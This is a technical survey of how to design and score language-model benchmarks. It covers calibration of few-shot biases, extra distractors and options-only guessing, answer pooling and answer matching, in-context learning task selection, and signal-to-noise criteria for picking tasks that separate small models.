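"Calibrate Before Use" identified three biases in GPT-3's few-shot answers. The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a set of encyclopedia topics with equally common labels, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

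To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replace the item with meaningless text such as "N/A" and record the probability the model gives each label. They then divide the model's probabilities for real items by these values. In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of "positive" and 38.2% of "negative". If it gives a review 60% for "positive", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the label becomes "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with two labels, the common corrections all amount to moving the threshold between them and differ only in how they choose the new threshold.

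Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report F1 averaged over the labels because favouring a common label can raise accuracy on unbalanced sets. They tested a correction that combines per-token averaging with division by the scores for meaningless inputs. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples.

| Dataset | Number of labels | F1 without correction | F1 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
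| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 55.9 | 73.1 |

Much of the apparent difficulty of the tasks with many labels came from the scoring. Five examples can show at most five of the 77 Banking77 labels, so they do little to offset the model's bias toward some of the other labels. On AG News and SST-5, where the examples could cover every label, the correction hurt performance. More labels do not always make a task harder. CLINC150 has almost twice as many labels as Banking77, but scores on it are higher, perhaps because Banking77 requires fine distinctions, such as between "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate".

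### Adding more options

Adding wrong options, or distractors, to a multiple-choice task lowers the chance level. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) raised the number of options in MMLU from four to as many as ten. Accuracy was 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 2 points to 9. Varying the prompt typically changed a model's score by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 or 5 on MMLU.

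However, MMLU-Pro also removed 5,886 questions that most of a group of small models could answer, and added harder ones from other sources. Assuming, as before, that a model either knows an answer or guesses gives a rough estimate of how much the extra options lowered scores just by making lucky guesses rarer. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, which corresponds to knowing 85% of the answers. With ten options it would then score about 86%, but it scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. The weaker Gemma 7B would have fallen from 62.4% to about 55%, but it scored 33.7%. Harder questions and more tempting distractors must explain most of each drop.

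Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, isolated the effect of the number of options by keeping the targets fixed. Models had to find the one sentence with a Korean spelling or spacing error among 4 to 100 sentences. With four sentences and easy distractors, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.98% and EXAONE 4.0 scored 99.83%. With 100 sentences, they scored 99.0% and 71.4%, a clear difference that did not appear with four. The study used only 30 target errors, so it is better evidence about the method than about these models' knowledge of Korean.

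Lee and Son interpret such drops as a sign that scores with few options overstate competence, but small error rates also add up over a long list. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of rejecting each correct sentence, independently of the others. It will reject all three distractors in a short list 94% of the time, but all 99 in a long list only 14% of the time. Some models did use cruder strategies, however. With harder distractors, HyperCLOVA X's score fell from 92.6% to 21.2%, and about 63% of its answers were among the first ten of the 100 positions.

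Extra options matter less if the model can work out the answer without using the list. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found no significant difference between 5 and 11 options for GPT-4o or the Llama models on 300 school maths problems.

Distractors can also add information without making a task harder. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) considered which wrong option a model chose, not just whether its answer was wrong. This roughly doubled the average Fisher information per item, which is as useful as having twice as many items. The method works because weaker and stronger models tend to choose different wrong answers.

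### Guessing from the options alone

Adding options does not make a task harder if the correct one stands out. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always chose the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

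Memorised answer keys did not seem to explain the models' success without the question. When Balepur and colleagues supplied the question but made all four options identical or left them blank, the models scored close to the baseline. Some of the success may have involved legitimate reasoning. When asked to guess the missing question and then answer it, Llama reconstructed the original in 42% of the 43 ARC cases where its guessed question could be answered from the options and led it to the right answer.

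Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. MMLU-Pro's increase from four options to ten therefore lowered the chance level but not the score a model could get without the question. Wang, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors, which may have made them easier to recognise.

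Without fine-tuning, the same small model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore the clues in the options. The 41% result therefore does not mean that ordinary models get that score from the options alone. Still, 10% is too low an estimate of the floor. Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting an options-only score next to the ordinary one, which would give readers a better estimate.

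### Stricter scoring of existing questions

An evaluator can also make existing questions harder without writing new options. CircularEval gives credit only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. A four-option question has four rotations, so a model that guesses randomly each time passes with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. A model that always answers "A" never passes. The method therefore reduces the effect of luck and position bias, but a model that reliably recognizes the right option by its style still passes every time.

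*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes answer pooling, which combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. The model must match each question to an answer, using each option at most once. With five four-option questions, pooling lowers the chance of guessing a single answer correctly from 25% to 5%, and the chance of guessing all five from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

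All 18 models scored lower with pooling on each of the eight benchmarks they attempted. On QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%, so the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 to 46 points. The longer list of options did not cause the drop. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced its wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as in the usual format.

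They call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", meaning marks the model had earned by ruling out bad options. That goes a little further than the evidence. Lower odds of a lucky guess would explain about 8 of the 24 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost. A model can also roughly know the answer and still confuse it with one of 19 alternatives, as in the Korean test. Some pooled options also answer more than one question, and a check by other models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this.

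Eltahir and colleagues suggest making a benchmark harder again by enlarging its groups of questions. When they went from three questions per group to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%. Most of that fall came from requiring six right answers instead of three, since the model's accuracy on single questions only fell from 70% to 64%.

### Grading written answers

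Free generation removes the clues in the options, but it makes the score less stable. A model that samples its words can write a different answer on each attempt, while the probabilities it assigns to fixed options stay the same. Small base models may also get almost nothing right in this format, which is one reason Gu and colleagues limit their standard to multiple-choice tasks.

A language model can grade responses in place of exact matching. In answer matching, the model under test sees only the question, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard problems from MATH, whose written answers a rule-based program can check reliably. They measured how well other methods agreed with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

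| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 as grader | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B as grader | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as grader, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 0.26 |
| Cloze formulation | 0.07 |

A small grader with the reference answer did better than a much larger one without it. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% against 52%), but the model often got different problems right under the two methods, so similar totals don't guarantee that two methods measure the same abilities.

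Cloze scoring leaves a model no room to work through a problem before it answers. This is a severe handicap on competition maths but matters much less when small base models answer simple knowledge questions, so the result for cloze need not contradict the studies that recommend it.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, whose answers are in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues found that good graders agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points, and the best models tested scored about 60%, so a benchmark that looks nearly saturated can become informative again. The ranking of models also changed. Testing without options cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

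Answer matching does not work for every question. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions, since many depended on their options or had several right answers, and the remaining ones were skewed towards science and mathematics. They also did not test whether a model could fool the grader by answering vaguely or listing several possibilities. Free-text answers do not guarantee that a benchmark stays difficult, either. Akhtar and colleagues found that open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as closed ones.

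### Why a suite needs all three formats

No single answer format is informative for models of every ability. When tested on the same facts, a small base model may score zero in free text, at chance when choosing a lettered option, and above chance in cloze format. A strong model may score near the ceiling when choosing a lettered option but still have room to improve in free text.

The formats also leave different abilities untested. Classification tests whether a model can apply one set of labels consistently, which many practical uses require. It doesn't test whether the model can explain its answer or produce anything other than a label. The score may also depend as much on the order of the examples in the prompt as on the task itself.

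Multiple-choice tasks cover many subjects with little effort, but a right answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it without seeing the options. These tasks also rarely test whether a model notices that no option is right. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers from each pool on QuALITY and allowed the reply "none", seven of the eight open-weight models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the questions whose correct answers had been deleted.

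Generative tasks are closest to how people use language models, but they can miss partial knowledge. A model that can't produce "iron" may still be able to rule out quartz, and only a format with options can show that.

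## Choosing tasks for few-shot and in-context learning

A task can suit a model's ability and still be a poor test of in-context learning. A good test has to show how much the examples in the prompt improve the model's score. The score without examples must leave room for improvement, and the score with many examples must be above the floor.

### Room for a gain

The table shows one model's accuracy (%) on four invented tasks, each with four answer options.

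| Task | 0 shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 | The model could already do the task. Examples could add 6 points at most, so the missing gain is weak evidence about learning. |
| B | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 | The model fails in this form even with 64 examples. The reason could be weak learning, missing knowledge or the answer format. |
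| C | 31 | 48 | 62 | 71 | Examples help, and other models' gains could be larger or smaller. |
| D | 66 | 63 | 55 | 41 | The model can do the task, but long prompts or these particular examples disrupt it. |

Only task C is suitable for measuring gains. Tasks A and B have almost the same gain for opposite reasons, so evaluators should report the scores as well as the difference between them.

How much examples raise a model's score depends on its zero-shot score. If examples raise a model's ability by one logit, a free-text score of 38% becomes 62%, but 95% only becomes 98% and 2% only becomes 5%. A task can still be useful if the zero-shot score is at chance, as long as the many-shot score is well above chance and below the ceiling.

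Comparing two models' gains also takes more items than comparing two scores, because it involves four scores, each with its own random error. On 500 items, the 40-point gain on task C has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the two scores are independent. The difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so the gains would have to differ by about 8 points for us to tell them apart. Using the same items for all four scores usually lowers these figures.

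Kapl and colleagues provide a good example of current practice. In October 2026 they compared three language models of about 3 billion parameters: a conventional one, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and a "looped" one that runs the same block of layers twice. They tested each with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 shots. For five multiple-choice tasks they averaged the centred accuracy,

(accuracy − c) / (1 − c),

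where c is the chance level. A score of 40% on a four-option task and a score of 60% on a two-option task both become 20%. For free-text tasks they used exact match without rescaling. They also limited the number of shots so that every prompt fitted the model's input window, since cutting a prompt short would have removed some of its examples.

Testing at several shot counts showed two trends that a single count would have missed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the grown model's lead over the conventional one widened with more examples, reaching about 7 points at eight shots. The looped model led at smaller shot counts, but the conventional model had almost caught up by eight.

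A model can improve more with context and still perform worse. Kapl and colleagues also measured how much each model's predictions improved between the start of a document and later positions. The looped model's predictions improved more than the conventional model's, but they were still worse at the end because they had started out worse. Similarly, a model can have a large few-shot gain because its zero-shot score is poor.

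### Recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". A model may recognise that it should judge sentiment, which it learned to do in training, and pay little attention to which review has which label. Or it may learn from the pairs how to label new reviews. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning. A benchmark for in-context learning should separate them, because a gain from recognition alone does not show that the model can learn anything new.

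The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 examples but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels. They used 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest of their six models on only six datasets. Scores typically fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores more, by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, and examples built from unrelated text also lowered most scores. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the format.

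Some of their tasks were too hard to test this properly. Even with correct labels, three of the models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets under the usual scoring method, so random labels could not lower those scores. Min and colleagues acknowledged the problem and gave those results less weight.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter (2022)* examined 17 classification datasets individually and found a much larger effect. On average, each percentage point of wrong labels in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. On a hate speech dataset, one model's accuracy differed by about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. The models performed very poorly on most of the datasets where labels hardly mattered.

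The two results are closer than they look. On a two-label task, random labels are right half the time, while labels that are all wrong give the model consistent examples of the opposite rule. At 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, random labels on such a task would lower the score by about 15 points. That is still far more than 2.6, but the studies also differed in their datasets, metrics and scoring methods.

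Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used a more sensitive measure, the probability that the model gives the correct label. They averaged it over 500 random sets of examples for each of nine tasks. Where a model did better than guessing with correct labels in the prompt, random labels almost always lowered this probability, though accuracy sometimes barely changed. The harm grew as the prompt got longer. A fixed set of 16 examples scored only by accuracy could therefore easily have hidden much of the effect.

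Pan and colleagues tested recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. With random labels, scores were above chance but changed little as models grew and examples were added. Even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while the largest models improved steeply. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones.

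This accounts for much of the disagreement, since most of the models in Min and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters or fewer. It also means the same task can test different things in different models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, so the mix of abilities a few-shot score reflects may change from one checkpoint to the next.

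An evaluator can divide a gain roughly into its two parts by adding a run with random labels. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 55% with random labels and 70% with correct ones, recognition accounts for 15 of the 30 points and the correct labels for the other 15. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* expresses the labels' share as

(correct-label score − random-label score) / (correct-label score − zero-shot score),

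which is 0.5 here. The ratio is meaningless for tasks like A and B above, where the denominator is close to zero. It may also understate recognition, because random labels can mislead a model as well as leaving it uninformed.

### Tasks that prior knowledge cannot solve

Evaluators can also choose a task that no model could do without the examples. The simplest way is to relabel an existing task. If "positive" and "negative" become "0" and "1", assigned at random for each prompt, a model without examples can only guess, so its zero-shot score is at chance and leaves the most room for a gain. The random assignment matters because even digits have associations. Pan and colleagues found that models tended to treat "0" as negative.

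A model that classifies sentiment correctly with arbitrary labels may have worked out that the labels stand for positive and negative sentiment, which it already understood. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. They also found that scores with arbitrary labels rose more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

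Reversing the labels, so that good reviews become "negative", is a harder test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently (2023)* reports that small models mostly ignored reversed labels and answered according to the words' usual meanings, while large ones could follow the examples. But in the models Kossen and colleagues tested, performance levelled off when the examples contradicted what the models had learned in training. A low score on reversed labels may therefore mean that a model could not set aside what it knew, even if it is good at learning unfamiliar rules.

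To test whether models can learn a new distinction from examples in the prompt, Kossen and colleagues used private messages that two of them had sent each other, which could not have been in any training set. They asked models which of the two had written each message. Llama 2 models beat guessing by a clear margin once they had seen enough examples.

Tests that use artificial languages are easier to replace if they leak into training data. Kapl and colleagues used a test in which each language has its own randomly generated rules for which symbol may follow which. The model reads strings from a language it has never seen and predicts the next symbol. Because the evaluator knows the rules, the score can account for every legal next symbol instead of only the one that occurred. However, skill with artificial strings may not carry over to the tasks people care about.

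### Many-shot tests

Prompts can now contain hundreds or thousands of examples. Many-shot benchmarks mostly use classification tasks with many labels, since showing each label even a few times requires many examples.

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses six datasets with 28 to 174 labels and puts one to five examples of each label in the prompt. On Banking77, a set of banking requests, most models improved with more examples, up to about three per label. In Discovery, the hardest dataset, the model must choose which of 174 linking words or phrases belongs between two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 14% right, and every other model scored close to zero.

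Discovery was therefore like task B for nearly all the models of 2024. A fine-tuned BERT model scored 87%, so the task is possible. But the dataset has at least 10,000 examples of each linking phrase, and the prompts had at most five of each. That may be too few to show the differences between 174 similar phrases, however well a model learns from context.

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a suite for testing models on long inputs, includes five classification sets with 6 to 151 labels. It replaces the label names with numbers to reduce the help from prior knowledge, and gives every label the same number of examples. The range of label counts makes it less likely that the same model will score at the floor or the ceiling on all five sets.

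A model might succeed on such sets by finding the few examples that most resemble the new item and copying their label. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested for this. At each of seven prompt lengths, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the item or the 10% least similar, and calculated

ratio = score without the least similar / score without the most similar.

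They then averaged the ratio over the seven lengths. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model relies on close matches. On two of the classification sets, the most similar 10% of examples alone gave nearly the same score as the full prompt.

Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, has five tasks with high ratios, which they call similar-sample tasks, and eleven with ratios near 1, which they call all-sample tasks. Four of the five similar-sample tasks are classification tasks. The all-sample tasks include maths, summarisation and science questions. The table gives average scores for two of the twelve models by prompt length in tokens.

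| Model | Task group | 1,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |

Only the similar-sample tasks show a large gain from examples. All-sample tasks have a ratio near 1, which could mean that a model has to learn from every example, as the name suggests, or that the examples make no difference. Zou and colleagues checked this by filling prompts with repeated examples instead of new ones, and found that new examples gave no significant benefit on some of the tasks. Those tasks mainly test whether a model can still work after reading a very long prompt. Llama's fall from 54.4 to 18.6 looks like task D. At 128,000 tokens, its maths solutions often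 became repetitive and got stuck in loops.

The HELMET classification sets are now too easy to separate the strongest recent models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended them to a million tokens and tested 26 models. Averaged over lengths from about 8,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 98.0. With 100 items at each length, that gap is about a third of a standard error. The sets still separate the full group of models well, with a standard deviation of 32 points. However, some of that spread reflects input limits instead of learning, because *ATLAS* cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model. Its average also gives about 80% of the weight to prompts of 256,000 tokens or more, so it does not show how much a model gained from extra examples.

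More recent work has moved beyond classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL (2026)* tests both classification and multi-step reasoning. For both, the model writes out its answer, and a program extracts the final answer and scores it by exact match. This shared format makes gains on the two kinds of task easier to compare.

### How few-shot suites choose tasks and examples

Xu and colleagues required FewCLUE tasks to reflect real uses, separate models while leaving a gap between machine and human performance, and give consistent results when the same model received different training examples. They also removed some easy items from two of the datasets. The number of training examples depended on the number of labels: 32 in total for tasks with up to three labels, 16 per label for four to 20 labels, and about eight per label for more than 20. A dataset of scientific abstracts with 67 labels therefore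 has 536 examples. Xu and colleagues intended the examples mainly for methods that adjust a model's weights, and a prompt containing all 536 would need a long input window.

Huang and colleagues required that a task's prompts could be lengthened, that a program could score the answers, and that it separated models. Neither set of criteria requires examples to improve the score. A suite chosen this way can rank models well and still contain several tasks like A.

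*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 21 Russian tasks, fixes one number of shots for each task. Twelve tasks have none, so they don't test in-context learning, and the other nine have two, four or five. The number also depends on the answer format. All four purely multiple-choice tasks have five shots, while no classification task has more than two. Fixing the number is a reasonable way to compare models on the same task, but the results cannot show whether examples help more in one format than in another. Testing that would require at least two shot counts per task.

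### Covering the three formats

The benefit of extra examples depends on the type of task. Zou and colleagues found that they reliably improved classification and, with diminishing returns, summarisation. Results for translation and reasoning were inconsistent, and maths scores rose only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong. A suite made up entirely of classification tasks would therefore overstate the benefits of many-shot learning.

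| Format | Tasks to include | Checks before adopting a task |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One with two to five labels, one with 50 or more, and a relabelled version of at least one of them | The prompt shows every label. Random labels give a lower score than correct ones. |
| Multiple choice | One that tests knowledge, and one whose examples demonstrate an unfamiliar rule | The formulation and scoring are the same at every number of shots. The score is well above what the options alone would give. |
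| Generative question answering | One with short factual answers, and one with worked solutions | The zero-shot prompt specifies the form of the answer. The gain remains when a grader accepts any correct wording. |

Multiple-choice tasks are the hardest to use as a test of learning because they usually have no fixed set of labels to learn, which is why Pan and colleagues left them out. Models mostly learn the format from the examples, though this can still make the score more useful. Qian and colleagues found that five-shot prompts usually worked better than zero-shot ones for testing small models, but this doesn't show that the models learned the task from the examples.

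In generative tasks, exact-match scoring can make a change of style look like learning. A model without examples may write "The painter was Marcel Duchamp" and get no credit, then write "Marcel Duchamp" after seeing a few short answers. Pairing the example questions with answers to other questions is a useful control because it shows the model the answer style without the correct answers. If the gain is just as large with these mismatched examples, it comes from learning how to phrase answers.

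### Variation from the choice and order of examples

Because accuracy can depend heavily on the order of the examples, as Zhao and colleagues found, a score from one set in one order can be far from the model's average, even on a benchmark with thousands of items. Practice varies widely:

| Study | Example sets |
|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Five, or three for the largest models |
| Kapl and colleagues | Three |
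| Zou and colleagues | Three |
| Kossen and colleagues | 500 |
| Pan and colleagues | A new set for every item |
| Fenogenova and colleagues | One fixed choice per task |

*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching (2025)* reports that many-shot researchers tend to draw one random set of demonstrations and reuse it for every test item. Reuse saves computation because a computer can process the long shared prompt once and store the result, but it also makes every item depend on the same draw.

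If a model's scores on m sets have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for its average over all possible sets is the mean plus or minus t·s/√m. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating s from only a few sets. The table shows the result for s = 4 points.

| Example sets | Multiplier t | 95% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 9.9 |
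| 5 | 2.78 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.9 |

Going from three example sets to five halves the width of the interval, so five is a sensible minimum, and ten is better if the evaluator can run that many. These intervals cover only the variation between example sets. The limited number of items and chance in training add further error. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once and state that their error bands do not cover differences between training runs.

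Drawing a new set of examples for each item, as Pan and colleagues did, takes less compute when prompts are short. A test of 500 items averages over 500 sets in one pass, and the ordinary standard error of an accuracy covers variation between both items and sets. However, the evaluator can't see how much scores vary between sets, which is useful to know when choosing tasks and is needed for FewCLUE's consistency criterion.

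Kossen and colleagues found a way to get scores at every number of shots with little compute. A language model predicts each token of its prompt from the tokens before it, so its prediction for the label of the tenth example is a nine-shot answer. One pass through a prompt with 50 examples therefore gives a result for each number of shots from 0 to 49. Repeating this with many random prompts produces the whole curve, which makes it easy to see whether a candidate task resembles A, B, C or D.

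To measure the effect of adding examples, an evaluator should keep the earlier ones and add to them, as Zou and colleagues did. Otherwise the 4-shot and 16-shot prompts differ in which examples they contain as well as how many. Examples should also be drawn at random. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning (2025)* describes methods that choose them by similarity, diversity or order. These can raise scores, but picking the examples closest to each item partly solves the item for the model. An evaluator who reports the best score from several sets of examples, instead of the average, should compare it with the maximum random baseline.

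When comparing two models, it helps to give both the same sets of few-shot examples in the same order and calculate the difference in their scores for each set, for the same reason that it helps to test them on the same items. If that difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across sets, it takes 16 sets for a true gap of 2 points to equal two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 2 points, four sets are enough.

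## Choosing tasks for small or partly trained models

Developers usually have to choose their training data before they can afford to train a large model on it. They train a small model on each candidate corpus and pick the corpus whose model scores best. Many standard tasks are useless for this comparison, because small models score at chance on them whichever corpus they were trained on. Early checkpoints of larger models have the same problem.

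### The four FineTasks criteria

Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes a 2024 search for tasks that could be used to compare web corpora in languages other than English. Many of the available tasks in those languages were machine translations of doubtful quality. The team collected 185 tasks in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. They trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens, and tested them at regular intervals without solved examples. For multiple-choice tasks they used the cloze formulation, which suits models this small. They then judged each task by four criteria.

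| Criterion | Measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with training | Spearman's rank correlation between training step and score, averaged over runs | At least 0.5 |
| Low noise | Mean final score divided by the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds | Above 20, except for generative tasks |
| Scores above chance | Best model's score minus the chance level | Judged task by task |
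| Stable ranking | Kendall's tau between the rankings of models at neighbouring checkpoints, after 15 billion tokens | Judged task by task |

Spearman's correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step and about 0 if there is no trend. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The noise criterion can't detect a task stuck at chance, because it divides the mean score by the noise and guessing earns a respectable mean. If models guess on n items with chance level c, the ratio is

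c / √(c(1 − c)/n) = √(nc / (1 − c)).

This exceeds 20 for any four-option task with more than 1,200 items and any two-option task with more than 400, so a separate test of distance from chance is needed, although most such tasks would also fail to show rising scores. The ratio can also be too low for useful free-text tasks. If models average 3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the ratio is only 10, even if the best model scores five times as much as the worst. This may be partly why generative tasks needed an exemption.

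The distance test also has a weakness, because it uses the best score of several models, which is usually above chance even if they are all guessing. Yauney and Mimno showed the same effect for the best of several prompts.

Hugging Face kept 96 of the 185 tasks and named the collection FineTasks. Some tasks were reliable in one language but not in another. For example, xWinograd, a translated pronoun task, worked in Russian but not in French. For XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the team had to try four Chinese versions before finding a reliable one, which was the only one native speakers had written.

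Before FineTasks, the DataComp-LM project for comparing English training corpora had picked out a core group of tasks with low-variance scores even at small scales.

### Whether small models predict larger ones

Hugging Face wanted tasks that would rank corpora the same way after 300 billion tokens as after 30 billion. It couldn't test this, so it settled for a precondition, which was that the ranking be stable over the short run.

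Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested the prediction itself by training the larger models as well. They used 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Their measure of success is decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of corpora that small and large models rank in the same order / all pairs.

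Tossing a coin would give 50%. If there are no ties, decision accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau.

With results averaged over ten multiple-choice tasks, models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora correctly. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training computation grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model needs only about 2% of the computation of the largest one. The 1-billion-parameter model's scores varied between runs on the same corpus, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The true order of the closest pairs is therefore uncertain, and some of the remaining errors are unavoidable.

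The tasks differed enormously in how much computation they needed:

- ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, gave useful predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. MMLU was also cheap to predict.
- HellaSwag gave little information up to a certain amount of computation, and then improved steadily.
- BoolQ was hardly better than a coin toss except at checkpoints of the largest models themselves.

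Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating it. None led to better decisions for the same amount of compute than ranking models of one size.

They found that a task might predict well because its scores vary little between runs with different seeds, as on MMLU, or because the corpora produce widely spread scores, as on ARC Easy.

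### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, combined these two properties into one number and studied it on 30 benchmarks. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score,

noise = standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores,

and the signal-to-noise ratio as signal divided by noise. The signal comes from a group of models with similar training computation.

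Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints. The signal is then 0.18, the noise is 0.015 and the ratio is 12. If noise between seeds were equally large, the FineTasks formula would give about 66. It would give the same value if all 25 models scored 33%, because, unlike the newer ratio, it doesn't depend on how far apart the models are.

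Measuring noise between checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether this could substitute for measuring other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying either the random starting values or the order of the training data. Tasks with noisier scores between checkpoints also tended to have noisier scores across these runs.

They then used the DataDecide models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Across the multiple-choice tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with it. That figure is slightly inflated, because they compared more than 20 measures of signal and kept the one that fitted best. But the relative standard deviation fitted almost as well, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice.

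The ratio is above zero even for equally good models, because their scores differ by luck. Among 25 equally good models, the gap between the highest and lowest score is typically about four standard deviations, and among five it is about 2.3. A ratio below four from 25 models is therefore weak evidence of any real difference, and ratios from groups of different sizes aren't comparable.

A task's ratio also changes with model size. For larger sizes, Heineman and colleagues measured the spread among at least eight open models trained with similar amounts of computation.

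| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (questions about social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

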